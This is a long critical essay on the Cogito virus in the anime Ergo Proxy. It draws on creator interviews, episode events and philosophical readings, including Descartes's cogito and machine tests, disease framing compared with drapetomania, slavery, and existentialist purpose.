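# The Cogito virus in Ergo Proxy: robot self-awareness as an infection

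## The series, its world and what its makers said

*Ergo Proxy* is a 2006 Japanese animated series about a city where servant androids become self-aware and the authorities treat this as an epidemic. The contagion is called the Cogito virus, after the "cogito" ("I think") of the philosopher René Descartes. Some infected androids commit murder, but the city hunts down and destroys infected androids whether or not they have killed anyone. What the virus stands for is less obvious than it looks, partly because the chief writer's description of the story does not quite fit the series as it aired.

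Manglobe, the animation studio behind *Samurai Champloo*, produced the show. Shūkō Murase directed it, Dai Satō was chief writer and Naoyuki Onda designed the characters. The 23 episodes, of about 25 minutes each, ran on the Japanese satellite channel WOWOW from 25 February to 12 August 2006. An English dub reached American television the next year.

According to a profile of Murase in *Newtype USA* in December 2006, the studio Manglobe approached him with a title for a futuristic detective thriller, a plot outline for the first three episodes and a design concept for the city. The studio then let Murase develop the idea, and he took it in a more existentialist direction. In *Dai Sato*, an interview published by Bridges and Chapman in 2017, Satō recalled that he had been working with Murase on *Samurai Champloo* and joined at his invitation. The official credits name neither man as the story's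 originator. Macdonald (2005), in *Ergo Proxy*, a notice on Anime News Network three months before the premiere, listed Manglobe under "original story".

Murase told *Newtype USA* that a series on a commercial network has to suit its time slot, sponsors and merchandise, whereas his team had only a DVD release and a pay channel to consider. He said there was "almost too much freedom". The team originally meant the immigrant Vincent Law to be the lead and the inspector Re-l Mayer to be a supporting character, but Re-l's role grew during the writing until they split the story between the two.

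### Romdo and its ranks

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ergo Proxy* (2021) dates the action to 7207, thousands of years after a climate disaster ruined the Earth. People survive in domed cities. The story begins in one of them, Romdo ("Romdeau" in some translations), which is orderly, comfortable and dull, a "boring paradise" to Re-l.

Romdo's full members, the Fellow Citizens, believe that they cannot have children naturally. Artificial wombs produce each new person to fill a particular role. Kuroda (2012), in *Science, Science Fiction and Speculation*, a Japanese study of the series, describes the installation, called "WombSys", as equipment for reproducing human beings. Romdo calls a person's purpose a *raison d'être*, French for "reason for being", and machines have one too. Couples who want a child depend on the city to allot them one, and at least one couple in the story has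 an android instead.

Immigrants from outside rank below the citizens and get the dangerous work. Vincent's unit, in Temporary Immigrant Sector FG, disposes of infected androids, which have been killing people. He puts up with the work because he hopes to become a model citizen. Dasgupta (2017), in *We are the world itself*, interprets the series in light of Japan's dealings with foreign labour after the 1990s crash, when industries came to rely on immigrant workers while national politics turned against opening the country to them.

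The androids, called AutoReivs, serve both citizens and immigrants. "Entourage" models attend a citizen and look mechanical, while "Companion" models look human. Other models are for leisure or combat.

The Regent, Donov Mayer, heads the city's government, and his Administration Bureau controls the bureaus for intelligence, information, security, and health and welfare. He is very old and communicates through four Entourage AutoReivs in the form of stone statues. Although the city destroys androids for thinking, these four are named after the philosophers Derrida, Husserl and Berkeley and the psychoanalyst Lacan.

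Ordinary citizens don't know what keeps their dome running. Long ago the original humans, the Creators, took refuge away from the Earth, leaving behind near-immortal beings called Proxies, engineered to restore the planet. The Proxies built the domes and made the people in them. No dome can function without its Proxy, and Romdo's government is secretly experimenting on one. The citizens, like their servants, were therefore manufactured for a fixed purpose, and the two groups are more alike than either supposes.

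Six characters matter most to the virus's story. Re-l Mayer is a 19-year-old inspector in the Citizen Intelligence Bureau and the Regent's granddaughter. Iggy, her Entourage, has served her since she was a child and works as her partner. Vincent Law is an unassuming immigrant from the city of Mosk with large gaps in his memory. Raul Creed directs the Citizen Security Bureau and reports to the Regent. Pino is a Companion with the body and mind of a child, whom Creed and his wife keep as a substitute daughter. Kristeva, who shares her name with the theorist Julia Kristeva, is Creed's Entourage and carries out his orders with complete loyalty.

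The plot starts as the detective story that Manglobe first proposed. Re-l investigates the murders with Iggy and encounters two enormously powerful humanoids, which she later learns are Proxies. Her investigation also leads to Vincent, who seems connected to the attacks. Meanwhile, a tragedy breaks up the Creed household, and Pino, now infected, runs away and attaches herself to Vincent. He flees the dome with her to escape the authorities. They live in a commune outside for a while, then Vincent sets off for Mosk to find out who he was. Re-l joins them later.

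### What Murase and Satō said

Murase and Satō have seldom discussed the virus, but several of their remarks about the series concern its title. In a 2007 interview printed in the fourth volume of the academic journal *Mechademia*, Murase said he had wanted to use the idea that everyone has another self inside, so that one person contains two personalities. He named Descartes's "cogito, ergo sum" ("I think, therefore I am") as the inspiration. Satō explained the title by saying it "sounds cool", *The New York Times* reported in 2008.

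Both accounts can be true. If the *Newtype USA* profile is right, the title came with the studio's first proposal, and Murase was describing how he interpreted the words, which leaves open why anyone chose them. His interpretation points to Vincent more than to the androids, because Vincent is the character with a second self inside him. He turns out to be the Proxy called Ergo, who arranged to become human and then lost his memory. The virus and this hidden self are named after the first and second words of Descartes's sentence.

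The allusion goes beyond the names. Kuroda cites the episodes as numbered "meditations", using the Japanese word that is also the title of Descartes's *Meditations*. The makers very likely wanted viewers to have Descartes in mind. Murase's remark about the title does not explain why they made self-awareness a disease.

Satō told the *Mechademia* interviewers that the team had not wanted to express Gnosticism openly. (Gnosticism is a family of ancient religious teachings in which a lesser, flawed maker created the material world.) But their own beliefs turned out to reflect Gnostic ideas, and when they saw how well the terms fitted, they decided to use them. Anyone who decodes the show's references should therefore be a little cautious, since at least one set of scholarly terms was a label for ideas that were already there. The philosophers' names on the statues may also be labels, or they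 may mean more.

The makers' later recollections are even vaguer. In 2017 Satō told Bridges and Chapman that the project was complex, moved too fast and had more ideas than the team could fit in. He said they wanted an image like "a darker breed of American superhero", and he compared the feel they were after to that of the television series *Daredevil* and *Iron Fist*. A superhero is usually a person with a second identity, and in that respect the comparison suits Vincent and agrees with what Murase said. In a 2022 group interview published by Manga Mavericks, Murase recalled *Ergo Proxy* as a chance to fix what he had not done well enough in *Witch Hunter Robin*, the first series he directed. He was talking about craft, and neither man mentioned the virus.

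Satō discussed the virus directly in a much earlier interview with the journalist Douglas McGray, for a project of the Japan Society, a cultural institution in New York. The Society's text is dated 29 November 2005, three months before the series began broadcasting and the day before a public talk by Satō that Japan Society's *Otaku Unmasked* (2005) advertised. In Satō's summary, a virus makes a group of robots, until then mere tools, aware that they exist, and they set out on a journey to find out who they are. They wonder whether their identity came from the infection or from the journey. Satō said this was meant to represent the human debate over whether our environment makes us who we are, or something inherent in us.

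Fans and reference works have repeated the passage ever since, often calling the robots' virus "Kojiro" by mistake. Kojirō is a Japanese man's name and has no place in the story. Somebody working by ear probably wrote it for "Cogito", and some copies correct it without comment. The error suggests that nobody checked the English closely, so little can be concluded from the finer details of the wording.

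A bigger problem is that the summary doesn't fit the finished series well. In the series, Vincent travels in search of his identity, rather than a group of robots, and the infected android who comes with him is a child. Satō also said that the robots all have philosophers' names, and gave Derrida, Lacan and Husserl as examples. Those three are the Regent's statues, which don't travel, while Pino, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points out, is named after Pinocchio. Perhaps Satō was protecting the secret about Vincent before the premiere, or the summary may reflect an earlier plan.

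Satō's plans could change as he wrote. In *Substantive Images*, an account of the public talk, Tatara reports that Satō first wanted the theme of *Ghost in the Shell: Second Gig*, another series he wrote for, to be what makes a human "human". Then he began thinking about Japan's policy of not accepting refugees, and wanted to work with that instead. He told the audience that a great deal of what goes into anime is the fears, hopes and issues circulating when people make it.

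Satō was speaking of a different show, but applying the comment to Romdo's immigrants would lend Dasgupta's reading some plausibility. *Everything feels like the future but us* (Daly, 2019) also links the series to the economy. It groups *Ergo Proxy* with three other series about humans and their machines that appeared between 2001 and 2006, while Japan was still living with the loss of secure work that followed the crash of 1990. The timing alone is weak evidence of what the makers had in mind.

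The 2005 interview shows that, shortly before the premiere, chief writer Satō intended the virus as a way to ask where a self comes from. He didn't say in the interview which answer he favoured, or whether he had one. Where the episodes depart from his intention, they should take precedence, because viewers have only the episodes to go on and Satō was one contributor to a story that belonged to the studio and that Murase had reshaped.

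Satō's comparison with the human debate doesn't fit androids exactly. In the human debate, the inherent side is whatever a person is born with. The virus takes that place for androids, but it reaches them from outside, sometimes after years of service, so it looks more like part of their environment. It resembles an inborn nature mainly in that the android never chose it and, if Satō is right that the machines were only tools before, had no earlier self that could have chosen it. The two answers can also both be true. The virus might give an android the capacity to be someone, while its later experiences determine who it becomes. If so, androids with the same infection could turn out very differently, depending on whom they live with and what they go through.

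## What the episodes show about infection

### The outbreak

In episode 1 the authorities wrongly blame infected AutoReivs for 42 deaths in a single night. Anime Rants' *Ergo Proxy Episode 01* (2022), the first of a fan blog's commentaries on the series, identifies the killer as Monad, a comatose Proxy whom Romdo's scientists had been studying. She woke just as the virus began to spread, broke out of her restraints and vanished. When Re-l tries to scan Monad's handprints, Iggy's eyes turn red and the government speaks through him to forbid it. In episode 2 Re-l discovers that somebody has erased Iggy's memory of recent events.

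The outbreak therefore gave Romdo a convenient explanation for a disaster that began in its own laboratory. Infected androids can still be dangerous. Vincent shoots one in episode 1 after it turns violent, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction interprets the virus as leading some of them to kill. Anime Rants thinks the series never makes clear whether any of them did. At least one case is fairly clear. Near the end, an infected AutoReiv knocks Raul Creed onto a large shard of glass, and he dies.

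People can still use infected AutoReivs as weapons, whatever the androids have begun to think about their own existence, so some of the violence isn't rebellion. In episode 7 a group of infected AutoReivs attacks Re-l, apparently on Creed's orders, and episode 10 reveals that the city's administration was behind the attempt on her life.

Romdo resets some of the infected units it captures instead of destroying them, which keeps the machine but removes the self it has just acquired. Vincent gets his assignments through Dorothy, an AutoReiv who acts as his secretary. Daly notes that Vincent regularly gets hurt doing this work, and that the city's rulers would lose nothing they valued if he died.

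An owner's suspicion can be enough to start a diagnosis. In episode 1, Creed's wife complains about Pino. Vincent tests Pino and correctly finds nothing wrong, since she hasn't caught the virus yet. Odd behaviour is a poor guide to infection because the government may be speaking through the AutoReiv, as it did through Iggy. Roe (2021), in *Ergo Proxy: Purpose in the Apocalypse*, says that self-awareness makes AutoReivs impossible to control. Disobedience is therefore the symptom that matters to the city, and an android that became self-aware but kept obeying would not show it.

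### The Turing Application

The androids' built-in personalities make detection harder still. Roe explains that every AutoReiv has basic programming for its role and a customisable personality called a Turing Application. The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a computer passes if a questioner can't tell its answers from a person's. Owners can turn the personality off with a spoken command. Re-l does this to Iggy in episode 1 because he is annoying her, and he goes quiet and flat. Pino's "mother" does the same to Pino.

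An uninfected android can therefore sound affectionate. Anime Rants describes Iggy and Pino in episode 1 as mindless machines following their programming, although Iggy fusses over Re-l and Pino behaves like a daughter. If that is right, Iggy could say the same affectionate words before and after infection, but would feel something only after. Turning the application off wouldn't show whether an android has feelings, because it would remove the speech and manner that a tester would have to judge by.

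Faces would not help a tester much either. Entourage models like Iggy have no features except glowing eyes, as Daly points out, while a Companion like Pino looks human whether or not she feels anything. Romdo's people are also an odd standard of comparison, because they are supposed to suppress their feelings. A calm, obliging android would fit in among them. In episode 2, the authorities tell immigrants that they must achieve full control of their emotions.

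According to Roe, the virus makes the Turing Application take over the android's whole being. The original programming stays and becomes interwoven with the personality, so the android comes to hold its old assignment as its own reason for living, and later becomes disillusioned. Roe quotes no character who explains this, so it is best taken as an inference from how the infected behave. But it would explain why they are hard to spot, since a newly infected android would begin by wanting to do its job.

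### Pino

According to Anime Rants' *Ergo Proxy Episode 06*, Pino's job as the Creeds' substitute daughter ended when Monad killed Creed's family in a rampage through a shopping mall, which Creed remembers in a flashback in episode 6. By episode 3, Pino is infected and on the run, and she shows Vincent the way out of the city.

Pino learns about feelings from the people she meets. Daly observes that she finds out what "sad" is by watching the exiles who live on Romdo's rubbish outside the dome, and in episode 5 she loses a friend there, a boy called Timothy. By episode 13 she is putting flowers on graves and saying that death is sad. Anime Rants' *Ergo Proxy Episode 13* (2022) describes how Re-l then starts to blame Cogito, stops herself, and asks whether Pino is unhappy now that she understands grief. Pino answers that she is probably happier, but can't say why.

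Pino's questions become stranger in episode 14, where a Proxy impersonates Vincent and Re-l. Kuroda quotes her telling the false Vincent that there are two of him and two of Re-l, and asking why there is only one Pino. Kuroda suggests that a mass-produced model would see nothing odd in duplicates. That may be right, but Pino has also noticed that she has no duplicate herself.

Pino remains a machine throughout. Later in episode 14, Re-l checks that she is talking to the real Pino by asking for their coordinates, and Pino supplies them at once. In episode 16, Pino copies Re-l putting on make-up, and Kuroda remarks that Pino's face looks inorganic while she is recharging.

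Pino leaves servitude, which is a little different from rejecting it. She never fights her owners and, as far as accounts of the series show, never harms anyone. In episode 13, Re-l still expects her to behave like a servant. Vincent sees her as a companion, and she stays with him because she is attached to him.

### Iggy

Iggy's task was to look after Re-l, and he never gives it up. In episode 12 she sends him back to Romdo with the body of a Proxy she has shot, while she stays with Vincent. In episode 13, "Wrong Way Home", he stops on the way, convinced that he has lost his purpose, and gives the body to the dead Proxy's android, which has followed the ship. Then he goes back to kill Vincent for taking Re-l from him.

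Iggy knocks Re-l unconscious and shuts her in the casket meant for the corpse. When she wakes, he insults her savagely, in rougher and more masculine Japanese than he has used before. Yet when she asks what he intends to do with her, he says that nothing will change and that he will keep protecting her and take her home. He sets off to shoot Vincent, who disarms him easily, then hurries back because he is worried about Re-l. The other android is attacking her to avenge its master and tries to blow them both up. Iggy takes the blast. Little more than his head is left, and he alternately rages at Re-l and begs her not to hate him until she ends his life. Afterwards she cries at his grave because she had not seen that he was suffering.

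The sources differ on when Iggy caught the virus. Daly puts it in episode 13. Roe says that in that episode Iggy reveals he has had it since before he and Re-l left Romdo. In *Ergo Proxy DVD 4*, a review of episodes 13 to 16, Kimlinger says only that nobody had known. Roe's version is more convincing because it relies on Iggy's own admission and also explains Daly's date, since the infection is revealed in episode 13. How he caught it is much less certain. It may have happened in episode 7, when infected androids attack Re-l in Romdo soon after she and Iggy are reunited. Some plot summaries mention a weaponised strain, which would imply that somebody engineered it, but Daly, Roe and Kimlinger don't mention one.

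If Roe is right about the date, Iggy was self-aware for several episodes while he travelled with Re-l and took care of her. She would have missed it even though he had been with her since childhood and her job was to investigate infected androids. He became violent only after she dismissed him. Ergo Proxy Wiki's *Raison d'être*, a fan-written entry, likewise traces his aggression to the loss of his task.

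It is harder to say whether he loved her. Anime Rants argues that he must have, because if only programming had made him care for her, he would have stopped once he was infected. That assumes the virus removes the programming, and on Roe's account it doesn't. The other android makes the question harder still, because it serves its master even after his death and dies trying to avenge him. A viewer who didn't know whether it was infected could take this for grief or for a routine that nobody had switched off.

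In a line that Kuroda quotes, Re-l says that if Cogito has caused the change in Iggy, it is a change equal to death. He is moving, arguing and disobeying her when she says this. By her reckoning, the obedient servant has died. Iggy does reject her authority, but he treats the duty she gave him as more binding than her orders, and he tries to carry it out by imprisoning her.

### Kristeva

Although Kristeva is loyal, Creed regards her as a possible spy in episode 6 because the Regent's council can see through the eyes of any Entourage. By episode 17 he has turned against the Regent and is looking into Romdo's secrets. Kristeva tells him about Rapture, a sealed weapon from the past that he later fires.

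Kristeva's infection is less certain than Pino's or Iggy's. The series implies it near the end, and according to Daly, the virus reaches every AutoReiv in Romdo, which would include her. She does not break down afterward, and in episode 23 she finds Pino, whom Creed has told her to look after, walking through the ruined city and leads her out. Star Crossed Anime's *Ergo Proxy Review* describes expecting something terrible to happen to Pino on that walk, but nothing does.

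Kristeva never visibly rejects servitude. Her last service to Creed is to carry out his wish, and by then he is dead or dying and can't enforce it. She may be obeying him or she may want to protect Pino, and her behaviour would look the same either way.

An infected android may therefore revolt, but it may also run away, cling to its duty until the duty becomes monstrous, or carry on much as before. The clearest difference among Pino, Kristeva and Iggy is whether they still had someone to look after or be with. Pino found Vincent and Kristeva was given Pino, but Iggy was sent away. This gives some support to the "travels" side of the question Satō posed before the premiere, although three characters are a small sample and their makers had built them very differently to begin with. The worst outcome may not even require the virus. Ergo Proxy Wiki compares Iggy with Daedalus, the city's chief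 physician, a human who also breaks down when he can no longer protect Re-l.

### The fall of Romdo and the Creators' plan

In episode 21 the virus spreads through Romdo and order breaks down. Creed urges the citizens to kill every AutoReiv, so the organised uprising in the city is by humans against androids. Proxy One, the Proxy who made Vincent's other self, murders the Regent, and the four philosopher statues are destroyed when the chamber collapses. Roe notes that the statues chant Descartes in the finale, which may mean the virus had reached even them.

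The virus was not the only cause of Romdo's destruction, though Daly attributes the destruction to it. Like any dome, Romdo needed a Proxy, and it had been relying on Monad, whom it had stolen from Mosk. Its citizens would have been in serious trouble even if every android had stayed obedient.

This dependence was deliberate, according to The A.V. Club's *Revisiting sci-fi anime Ergo Proxy reveals more than edginess and pretension*, a twentieth-anniversary essay from February 2026. The Creators wanted workers to restore the Earth and then disappear. They made the Proxies vulnerable to sunlight. They also made the new humans sterile, so only artificial wombs powered by Proxies could produce more people. Once the sky cleared, the Proxies would die and the people would die out after them. According to Kuroda's account of the quiz show answers in episode 15, a chain collapse of methane deposits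 had killed 85 per cent of life on Earth, the Creators released 300 Proxies, and the "pulse of awakening" marks the end of the project.

The virus appears in episode 1 together with that pulse, which suggests that it was part of the same timetable. Anime Rants' *Ergo Proxy Episode 15* (2022) supposes that humanity hadn't planned for the virus. Most accounts that cover the ending disagree, but they differ on what the Creators wanted it for.

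Daly calls the virus a secret contingency plan. If biological humans could never return, infected androids were to serve as vessels for human souls and continue the human project. The A.V. Club gives a grimmer explanation, that the infected androids were an extra measure to finish off any survivors. The fan-edited site TV Tropes says the virus was meant to give the androids a "soul" so that they could found their own civilisation and go on cleaning the planet. That plan was made for an empty world and went wrong because people and Proxies were still alive. The androids attacked them to make the world empty.

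Each version has trouble fitting the plot. A contingency in case humans never return makes little sense if it starts while their ships are on the way back, so TV Tropes has to suppose that it misfired. The A.V. Club's version fits the timing and the cruelty of the rest of the scheme, but it leaves the Creators with a planet full of self-aware androids to deal with when they arrive. It also poorly describes what the infected do at the end. In episode 23, Pino and Kristeva rescue Re-l, one of the series' clearest examples of a straggler, as she hangs from a broken walkway above a fatal drop.

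The disagreement also reflects different ideas of the Creators. Daly says an accident at the start of the project made the new humans infertile, while The A.V. Club says the Creators engineered the infertility. If it was an accident, the Creators might well want heirs, but if they bred a workforce to die out, they might want someone to complete its extinction.

Dialogue from the last episode should settle why the virus was made, but Daly cites episode 23 for the "souls" claim without quoting a line, and The A.V. Club quotes none for its own claim. Daly does quote an exchange in which Pino asks Kristeva why she is different from the other AutoReivs. Kristeva replies that Pino isn't, and that her Cogito is simply Pino following her own will, the sign of a "fledgling self". Her answer explains what infection is for the infected android, but not why anyone made the virus. It fits the idea that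 the android has a soul of its own better than the idea that it is a vessel for somebody else's soul or a killer carrying out a programme. By Daly's account, a character in episode 8 also describes the virus as creating a soul in AutoReivs. Neither passage establishes that the Creators intended this, so the quoted dialogue leaves the purpose of the virus open.

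## How critics have read the virus: Descartes, disease and slavery

The Cogito virus takes its name from an argument Descartes published in 1637. The same book gives two tests for telling a machine from a person, which would be more useful to Romdo's inspectors than the argument.

### The cogito and the two tests

In *A Discourse on Method*, Descartes looked for a belief that no sceptic could shake. He treated as false anything he could find the slightest reason to doubt. The senses sometimes mislead, so he set aside what he had learned from them. People make mistakes even in simple geometry, so he set aside his proofs too. Any thought he had while awake could also come to him in a dream, so he supposed that everything in his mind was an illusion. Then he noticed that while he was trying to think everything false, he had to be something to think it. He found that he could not doubt "I think,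 therefore I am", and he made it the first principle of his philosophy.

In the second of his *Meditations*, published in 1641, Descartes takes the doubt further by imagining a powerful demon bent on deceiving him. Even then, he has to exist to be deceived. He also words the conclusion more carefully, saying that "I am, I exist" is true each time he says or thinks it. He allows that if he stopped thinking altogether, he might stop existing.

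An infected AutoReiv really is in the power of something like Descartes' demon. Romdo can erase its memories, as somebody erased Iggy's, and can speak through its mouth. It therefore has good reason to doubt its past, and even whether the words it speaks are its own. The cogito still works for it, because it can't be wrong about existing while it wonders whether it exists.

Only the thinker can have that certainty, because the argument starts from a thought that an onlooker isn't having. If Re-l hears an android say "I think, therefore I am", a recording could have said the same, so the statues' chanting of Descartes in the finale doesn't prove that they are infected. In the second Meditation, Descartes looks out of a window and remarks that he sees only hats and cloaks, which might cover machines driven by springs, but he judges that they are people. The people of Romdo have to make the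 same sort of judgement about androids, which they know to be machines.

Descartes did think behaviour could settle the matter. In the fifth part of the *Discourse* he imagines machines that look like us and copy our actions, and he gives two ways to tell them from people. The first is to talk to them. A machine might utter words, and might even cry out that it was hurt when touched in a certain place, but it could never arrange words flexibly enough to answer whatever anyone said to it, as the dullest person can. The second is to see how well they handle a wide range of tasks. A clock keeps time better than we do, but a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each thing it does, whereas reason works on every occasion. Descartes thought no machine could have enough parts to cope with everything that happens in a life, so it would eventually fail at something.

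AutoReivs seem to pass both tests before they catch the virus. In episode 1, Iggy banters with Re-l, runs her household and helps her investigate murders. AutoReivs may already have been thinking, in which case Satō was wrong to call them mere tools, or a machine may be able to talk and cope without thinking, in which case the tests don't detect thought. Either way, the tests can't distinguish infected AutoReivs from uninfected ones, so Romdo has to rely on disobedience as the symptom.

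Descartes would have rejected the premise of the story. He held that the reasoning soul could not arise from matter and had to be specially created. In his view, a program could not make a machine think unless the program's author could also create souls. The series uses his "I think, therefore I am" without the theory of the soul that he built on it.

### A self, or only thoughts

The cogito may claim too much. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist and philosopher, objected that introspection reveals thoughts but no separate thinker who has them. Merlo's *A defence of Lichtenberg* quotes his remark, "It thinks, we should say, just as we say, it lightnings." Nobody supposes that the "it" in "it lightnings" is a thing that flashes. Russell (1945), in *Russell on the Cogito*, likewise objects that Descartes was entitled only to "there are thoughts" and that the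 word "I" is a convenience of grammar.

Following the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, Merlo splits the cogito into three stages. Some conscious thinking occurs, the thinker judges "I am thinking", and the thinker then infers "I exist". Lichtenberg's objection is to the step from the first stage to the second. To show that this step isn't automatic, Merlo imagines a community whose members believe that every brain houses several selves, which do its thinking together. On noticing a thought, a member would say at most "we are thinking". This belief may be far-fetched, but a rational person could hold it, and introspection alone wouldn't refute it. Merlo concludes that "I am thinking" depends on a theory of what selves are, which nobody can establish just by looking inward.

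That community's belief would suit an infected AutoReiv. If Roe is right, the virus combines a servant's programming with a customisable personality chosen by someone else, and in an Entourage the government can also see through its eyes. When Iggy rages at Re-l and then begs her not to hate him, "we are thinking" might describe him more accurately. It might also describe Vincent, whom Murase conceived as two personalities in one person.

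The usual reply to Lichtenberg comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, and McGinn is sympathetic to it in *The Cogito*. It holds that every thought must have a thinker, just as every pain must be somebody's pain. On this view, a virus that gave an android thoughts would ensure that somebody was there to think them. But McGinn points out that "someone exists" is a weaker claim than Descartes's conclusion that *he* existed. The difference matters for the androids because, on one account of the Creators' plan, the infected were to be vessels for human souls. The thoughts in an android's head might then belong to someone other than the android.

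*Descartes' Flash of Insight*, a defence of the cogito, also holds that thoughts without a thinker make no sense, but it puts more weight on the will. Descartes has to turn his will against habit and received opinion and then resist the deceiver, so he discovers something that acts as well as thinks. Kristeva explains Pino's Cogito to her as Pino following her own will, which is closer to this reading of Descartes than to one centred on doubt. This reading also makes Romdo's crude symptom look less foolish, since defying whoever controls you would be a fair sign of a self, though it would miss any android that freely chose to go on serving.

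Kristeva also calls Pino's Cogito the sign of a "fledgling self", which suggests that the self is unfinished. This could fit with Satō's question about infection and journey if the virus starts the thinking and a self forms afterwards, from what the android does and whom it meets. Pino seems to follow this pattern as she slowly learns about sadness. Iggy is harder to explain this way, because he already had years of habits and attachments for a self to form around as soon as he began thinking.

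### In what sense a disease

People call something a disease for several reasons, and the Cogito virus meets some of them better than others.

By the end of the series, the Cogito virus has spread to every AutoReiv in Romdo. This contagion explains why the authorities fear self-awareness, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with being self-aware, since jokes, languages and religions also spread without making anyone ill.

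A disease also stops a thing from working as it should, but whether the virus does this depends on who decides what an android is for. In Romdo, a servant that ignores orders is considered broken. But if the Creators planned the virus, as most accounts of the ending have it, an infected android is working as they intended, and one that resisted infection would be faulty. Daly similarly argues that the virus looks like a glitch in the programming until the story reveals it as part of the plan. Infection also doesn't always end an android's usefulness to its owner. Kristeva goes on serving Creed, and Iggy's trouble is that he can't stop looking after Re-l.

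Harm is the sense of disease that matters most to a patient. Iggy suffers terribly and dies. Pino comes to know grief but thinks she is probably happier for it. Kristeva shows no sign of distress. Much of the damage to infected androids comes from people who shoot them or wipe their memories. Harm also usually means a change for the worse, and if an uninfected AutoReiv feels nothing, it has no well-being to lose, although the virus, like birth, makes suffering possible.

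So "disease" fits the virus best from the owners' point of view. A real diagnosis once treated a problem for slaveholders as an illness in the people they enslaved. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, claimed that a disease of the mind caused enslaved people to run away. He named it drapetomania, from Greek words for a runaway slave and for madness, and told slaveholders they could almost entirely prevent it. He advised them to keep their slaves submissive, to avoid both cruelty and any hint of equality, and to whip those who turned sullen without what he considered a cause.

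No known statement by Murase or Satō points to Cartwright, so this is a comparison and not a source. There is also an important difference, since drapetomania didn't exist. Enslaved people were human beings who needed no infection to want their freedom, while the Cogito virus does change the machines that catch it. But in both cases, those in charge treat a servant's departure as a medical problem and so avoid asking whether the servant had a reason to leave.

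Romdo also treats its citizens' feelings as medical problems. Daly notes that Entourages monitor their owners' heart rates and prompt them to calm down, and that doctors label Re-l "hysterical" when she is angry and frustrated after a Proxy injures her. Since the city treats human anger as a symptom, it would probably treat an android's anger the same way.

### Slaves who make their owners feel human

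Daly makes the fullest case that the series is about slavery, and begins with the owners. Romdo grows its citizens from stored patterns, assigns them their purposes and discourages them from feeling much, so they have good reason to wonder how they differ from their machines. Re-l had known only in the abstract that people and AutoReivs come off the same production lines, and seeing the artificial womb shakes her. Daly claims that the citizens manage this unease by keeping machines as slaves, because feeling like masters lets them feel human.

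Daly supports this reading partly with names, conjecturing that "AutoReiv" combines "automated" and "slave" while acknowledging that this is never stated in the series. The sounds fit, since the Japanese rendering of the English word "slave" is *sureivu* and the androids are called *ōtoreivu*, but none of the series' makers has confirmed it. Daly also reads "Romdo" as "Rome" plus "dome", a city modelled on a slaveholding civilisation, and cites Friedrich Nietzsche's essay "The Greek State". Nietzsche argued that a privileged few could create art only because a mass of slaves did the work. Romdo's citizens create very little, and in Daly's version the slaves keep up the appearance of a great human society.

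Daly's reading draws on Julia Kristeva's theory of the abject, which is whatever people must push away to keep their sense of where they end and the rest of the world begins, such as vomit, excrement, rubbish and corpses. The abject horrifies people because it blurs that boundary. Daly extends the idea by arguing that Romdo creates its outcasts so that it can have a boundary at all. The exiles live on the city's rubbish, the immigrants wear distinctive red clothes and do the dangerous work, and the androids serve. Vincent is himself an outcast, and he hunts infected AutoReivs on behalf of people who won't touch him or them.

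This theory explains Romdo's disgust at both immigrants and androids, which a simple fear of killer robots would not. It is weaker at explaining why citizens keep androids, since their wish for help, company and, in the Creeds' case, a child is reason enough. The name of one android, Kristeva, is a poor reason to prefer the theory, because the show's makers seem to have chosen such names loosely.

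Daly also blames Descartes for the masters' outlook, arguing that a self which defines itself against everything outside it will come to think itself superior, and that conquest naturally follows. The cogito doesn't imply that, because it gives the thinker no information about anyone else. But later in the *Discourse* Descartes did write that practical knowledge could make us "lords and possessors of nature", and he denied that animals have any reason at all. Those passages support Daly's charge better than the cogito does.

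Daly then interprets the virus as a spread of emotion. In this reading, androids pass one another the ability to feel and show emotion, much as people pick up feelings from each other. In a city that has dulled its own emotions, the androids become more human than their owners, who call the change a sickness. This fits Pino, who learns sadness by watching sad people. It is harder to reconcile with the Turing Application, which already lets an uninfected android sound fond or cheerful. Descartes, too, accepted that machines can imitate the natural movements that express passion. For Daly's account to work, the virus must add the feeling behind the display, and viewers can't see that change.

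Mastery ends when the dome collapses. Daly draws here on the film scholar Vivian Sobchack, who distinguished stories that welcome the alien because it turns out to be like us from stories that abandon the idea of an original model others should resemble. In Romdo, the Fellow Citizen was the one approved way to be human, and everyone else ranked lower. After the city falls, a manufactured woman and two androids rescue one another and leave without first having to qualify as citizens.

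That is a fair description of the last scenes, but it is hard to reconcile with Daly's own explanation of the virus. If the Creators designed it so that androids could house human souls, then the virus that frees the AutoReivs from Romdo also serves the Creators, who are older and more distant masters. The androids would be free only because the Creators' plan failed or because they ignored it.

Daly also discusses the lines that appear before the first image of the series. They come from Michelangelo's reply to a poet who had praised his statue *Night* as so lifelike that she would speak if somebody woke her. Writing in the statue's voice, Michelangelo said she was glad to be stone while "the agony and shame last", and asked not to be woken. Daly takes this as a refusal to join the one approved model of humanity. The lines can also be read more simply as a warning about self-awareness, since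 the first episode is called "Awakening" and a machine that wakes up in Romdo faces agony and shame.

### Losing an assigned purpose

Critics who approach the series through existentialism put less weight on who owns whom. Existentialists hold that human beings come into the world without a purpose and have to make one. Jean-Paul Sartre contrasted them with a paper knife, whose maker knows what it is for before it exists. An AutoReiv starts out like the knife, with a purpose chosen by its maker. Roe thinks the virus conveys the theme of *raison d'être* better than the dialogue does, even though the characters constantly repeat the phrase, and that Iggy is the best example. His duty to protect Re-l keeps him going but also causes his worst pain. When he dies, Re-l begins to see him as someone rather than something.

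The A.V. Club extends this to the whole cast. The Creators gave Proxies, citizens and androids each a purpose that turns out to be a lie, and most despair when they find out, but the three travellers carry on. Re-l refuses to die with her city, Vincent survives the sunlight that should have killed him, and Pino outlives the family she was built to console. When the walkway gives way in the last episode, Re-l can't see Pino's glider through the fog below. She says "I believe" and lets go, trusting Pino, another reject, instead of a god or a plan.

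Serdar Yegulalp, writing for the anime site Ganriki, reads the series as a story about what becomes of God's creatures when God dies. The virus is the first example: an infected android stops obeying its human gods and leaves the city, much as Adam and Eve disobeyed God and left Eden. Yegulalp asks whether Iggy's devotion is genuine or left over from the time when Re-l was his goddess. A believer who loses God could similarly ask whether a conscience formed in church is genuine or left over from faith.

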